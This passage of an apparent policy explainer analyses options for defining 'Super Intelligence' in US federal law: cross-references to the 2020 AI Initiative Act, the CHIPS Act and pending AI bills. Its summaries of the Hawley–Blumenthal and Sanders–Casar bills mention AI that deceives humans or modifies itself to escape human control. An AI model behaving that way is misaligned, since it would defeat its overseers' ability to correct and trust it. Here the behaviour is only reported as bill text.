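The lack of a public draft is only weak evidence that Kratsios missed the deadline. The published summaries of the order mention no duty to make the draft public, and White House staff often circulate such papers privately for weeks. Missing the deadline would have no legal consequences, and only the president could hold him to it.

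### How other laws borrow the present definition

The effect of a new definition depends on how each statute refers to the old one. Wiley expects changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the laws that authorize AI work at NIST, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy.

The 2020 Act contains the definition, so an amendment would change the meaning of "artificial intelligence" throughout the act, including in its research programmes at NSF and the Department of Energy. It is less clear whether the amendment would also apply to NIST's main instructions on AI standards. Congress originally wrote the definition for "this division", meaning the whole AI part of the 2021 defence law, according to the notes that Counsel Stack prints with it. That part also created the NIST instructions, but Congress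 inserted them into an older statute about NIST, and the Code prints them in a different chapter. A careful drafter would state whether the new definition applies to them.

The research provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act borrow the definition by citing the section of the 2020 Act that contains it. An amendment to that section may not carry over to them, because courts often presume that a statute citing another by section number adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. The Supreme Court described this rule in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) and distinguished statutes that refer to a general subject, which follow the law on that subject as it changes.

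Under this rule, if Congress amended section 9401(3) in 2027 and did nothing else, a judge could still apply the 2020 wording to the CHIPS and Science Act. The rule is a presumption that other evidence of what Congress intended could outweigh. Congress could remove the doubt with a conforming amendment, for example one that makes the CHIPS and Science Act cite the definition "as amended" in 2027.

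Laws with their own definitions would not change. The duty to publish inventories of AI uses, for instance, depends on the five-part 2018 definition, so a drafter who wanted inventories to cover the same systems as the new term would have to amend that law separately.

### Renaming the existing definition

The simplest draft would keep the present definition and add the new name. It could read:

"Section 5002(3) of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is amended by striking 'The term "artificial intelligence" means' and inserting 'The terms "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" mean'."

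The draft would cite section 5002(3) of the act because Congress has never enacted title 15 of the Code as a statute in its own right. The Code's editors would then update section 9401(3) to match.

If the definition included both names, every law that cites it would keep working without conforming amendments. Congress could separately decide whether to rename bodies such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

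A draft that removed "artificial intelligence" from the statute books would need far more work. Congress did something similar on a smaller scale in Rosa's Law of 2010, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in several federal health, education and labour statutes. The law listed the provisions it amended and said that Congress did not intend to change anyone's coverage, eligibility or rights, and that states did not have to change the wording of their own laws. A law about SI would benefit from a similar statement, because lawyers tend to assume that Congress changes a word in order to change the law's meaning.

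Congress could make the change with a single clause treating every mention of artificial intelligence in federal law as a mention of SI, like the clause in the House's Gulf of America bill. This is riskier for AI than for the Gulf, because a clause that also gave SI a single definition would override the 2018 definition wherever other laws use it. Agencies would then have to work out again which systems belong in their inventories. To avoid this, the clause would have to change the name while leaving each law's own definition in place.

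### Widening or narrowing it

A wider definition could follow the OECD's 2023 revision, which would settle the small doubts about whether the current definition covers image generators and agents that pursue goals nobody gave them. A much wider version could drop the three steps in the current definition's second sentence, so that even a payroll calculator with fixed rules might count as AI.

Widening the definition would do little harm in the 2020 Act itself, which mainly sets out what research agencies should fund and coordinate. Agencies could support more kinds of project, but the same money would be spread across them. The danger is in laws, regulations or contracts that attach duties to the definition. The drafter would have to search for these before changing it, because a company could otherwise acquire a reporting duty through an amendment that nobody thought of as regulation.

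A narrower definition that covered only frontier systems would fit the reason Trump's order gives for the new name, but it would fit the 2020 Act badly. For example, a university's modest model for predicting crop disease would no longer qualify for the money that the act sets aside for AI research. NSF could still fund the work under its general powers to support science, but the university would have to compete for different money.

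The CHIPS and Science Act would reduce the effect, because its list of technologies for NSF to focus on includes machine learning and "related advances" as well as artificial intelligence. The crop model would therefore remain eligible under that list even if Congress updated the act to refer to the narrower definition. A narrow definition would also need a transitional clause to protect grants already made.

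### Replacing it

Congress could instead repeal the definition of artificial intelligence and enact a new one for SI. This would require the most conforming amendments, because the 2020 Act uses the old term throughout and the CHIPS and Science Act would cite a definition that no longer existed. Under the rule in *Jam*, a judge would probably still apply the repealed text when interpreting the CHIPS and Science Act. Federal research agencies would then have to apply a definition no longer in the current Code.

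Executive Order 14434 and Trump's 2025 order on American AI leadership both use the definition of AI in section 9401(3). If Congress changed that definition, the president would have to amend the orders or explain which version applies to them.

Replacement does have one benefit. A drafter who had to revise all these provisions anyway could also repeal the 2018 definition and give federal law a single test. Agencies would then no longer need one definition for research and another for their inventories. However, the change would also start a new argument over borderline systems, such as the cleaning robot with fixed rules.

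### Adding a category for the most capable systems

The last main option is to leave "artificial intelligence" alone and define Super Intelligence as a smaller category within it. Existing laws would need no conforming amendments, since none of them uses the new category yet. Congress could then impose duties or set aside research money for that category alone.

The drafter would have to specify which systems the definition covers. A threshold for training computation, like the one in California's frontier law, is easy to check. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a dangerous model trained with half the threshold amount would fall outside the definition. A test of what the system can do would identify dangerous models more reliably, though somebody would have to run the test and decide what counts as passing. Congress could authorize an agency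 to update the threshold, which *Loper Bright* permits.

Reserving "Super Intelligence" for frontier systems in statute would also conflict with the broader meaning in Order 14434. Agencies have used "SI" this autumn for everything from scientific models to chatbots, and those documents would become misleading. Trump would have to change his order or leave his officials with two meanings of the term.

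| Option | 2020 Act | CHIPS and Science Act | Laws using the 2018 definition | Conforming amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new name to the old definition | Same systems | Same systems | No change | None essential |
| Widen the definition | More systems | Possibly the old scope | No change | Update the reference in the CHIPS and Science Act; state whether NIST's provisions follow |
| Narrow the definition | Fewer systems | Possibly the old scope | No change | As for widening, plus protection for existing grants |
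| Repeal it and define SI afresh | Old term left undefined unless amended | Probably the repealed text | No change unless Congress repeals that definition too | All provisions that use or cite the old definition |
| Add a smaller category | No change | No change | No change | None until another law uses the category |

If Congress wants to put "Super Intelligence" in the U.S. Code, the safest way is to add it as a second name for artificial intelligence. A separate category for frontier models would be more useful, because the present definition does not distinguish a frontier agent from a spam filter. "Frontier model" would be a better name for that category, since officials already use "Super Intelligence" to mean something else.

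### From a White House draft to a law

A White House proposal usually goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first. OMB circulates it to the agencies it would affect, collects their objections and decides whether the proposal is consistent with the president's programme. NSF or the Department of Energy could point out at this stage that a narrow definition would disrupt their grants.

The White House then needs a member of Congress to introduce the text as a bill. In the House, the bill would probably go to the Science Committee, which handled the 2020 Act. The Senate divides the same subjects among several committees, with NIST under one and energy research under another. A committee can rewrite the draft completely or never schedule a vote on it, and most bills never get out of committee.

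A bill that gets through committee still faces the full Senate, where it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

A short definition is more likely to pass as part of a larger bill than on its own. The 2020 Act passed this way, after House members had first introduced it as a separate bill in March of that year. Supporters of a definition of SI have little time to add it to a larger bill in the present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it.

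### The recommendation under Order 14365

Kratsios has received a similar task before. In section 8 of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025), Trump told him and the president's special adviser for AI and crypto to jointly prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would override conflicting state laws on AI. Trump set no deadline and told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most matters of data centre infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI.

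The White House published the result on 20 March 2026, a little over three months later. It was a short set of policy recommendations under seven headings, without bill text, so members of Congress still had to turn it into legislation. In early June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on the House's latest attempt at federal AI rules. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. No uniform framework had become law by early December.

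The precedent suggests that Kratsios will probably deliver a proposal, even if late, but that it will not bring a statute much closer. The comparison is inexact because overriding state laws is far more controversial than defining a term. The Senate had already voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill. On the other hand, large technology companies lobbied for a single national rule, while no industry seems likely to spend money to have "Super Intelligence" in the US Code.

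Order 14434 does ask for something more finished. Kratsios has to supply legislative language, which a member could introduce the same day.

### Definitions in bills before Congress

Many members of Congress have written AI bills that either borrow an existing definition of AI or define something narrower. The CREATE AI Act, introduced in 2025 to give researchers access to computing power and data, would add a new part to the 2020 Act and so rely on its definition. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill of October 2025 on children's use of AI companions, defines chatbots and companions instead. A change to section 9401(3) would directly affect the CREATE AI Act but might not affect the GUARD Act.

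The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics. It operates autonomously for long periods, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and it may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

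Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a stricter proposal on 23 September 2026, six days before Trump signed his order. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the proposal would ban superintelligence, which it describes as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Because either condition is enough, the ban could cover a system with narrow abilities if it were capable of destroying humanity, although researchers would not usually call such a system superintelligent.

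The proposal also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a product. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems.

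Suppose Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill and also gave the name Super Intelligence to everything in section 9401(3). NSF would then have to fund Super Intelligence under one statute, while another made superintelligence illegal. Courts could apply both, because judges would follow each statute's own definition despite the similar names, but everyone else would have more trouble telling the terms apart. Under the bill, the new department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. American diplomats, who now write "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, would have to explain to other governments that they wanted to ban only a small part of it.

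The conflict would be worse if Congress used Super Intelligence for frontier systems only. A frontier model might well be able to deceive people or help with weapons design, so the same model could qualify for federal support as Super Intelligence and fall under the ban because of its precursor characteristics. Congress would have to decide which law prevailed, because a judge could not settle the question from a difference in spelling.

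### The chances of enactment

The administration is serious about the name. Its policy site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, applies the new term even to orders that Trump signed in 2025, so his plan to export American AI technology now appears as "The American SI Stack". A committee chair who supports the name could add "Super Intelligence" to a research or defence bill, much as "Gulf of America" got into the 2025 tax and spending law, and members focused on larger disputes might let it through.

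That would fall well short of a general definition. Congress has not gone that far with Trump's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, although neither needed a definition.

Political conditions have also worsened for Trump since he signed the order. After their gains in November, Democrats have little reason to give him a symbolic victory without getting something in return, and they could demand safety rules. That bargain looks difficult too, because the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a preference the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

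Congress therefore looks unlikely to pass a general definition of "Super Intelligence" during the rest of Trump's term. An isolated use of the phrase in a larger bill is more plausible. Congress may well also define the most capable systems, since several members want to regulate them, but those members' bills use other names for such systems.
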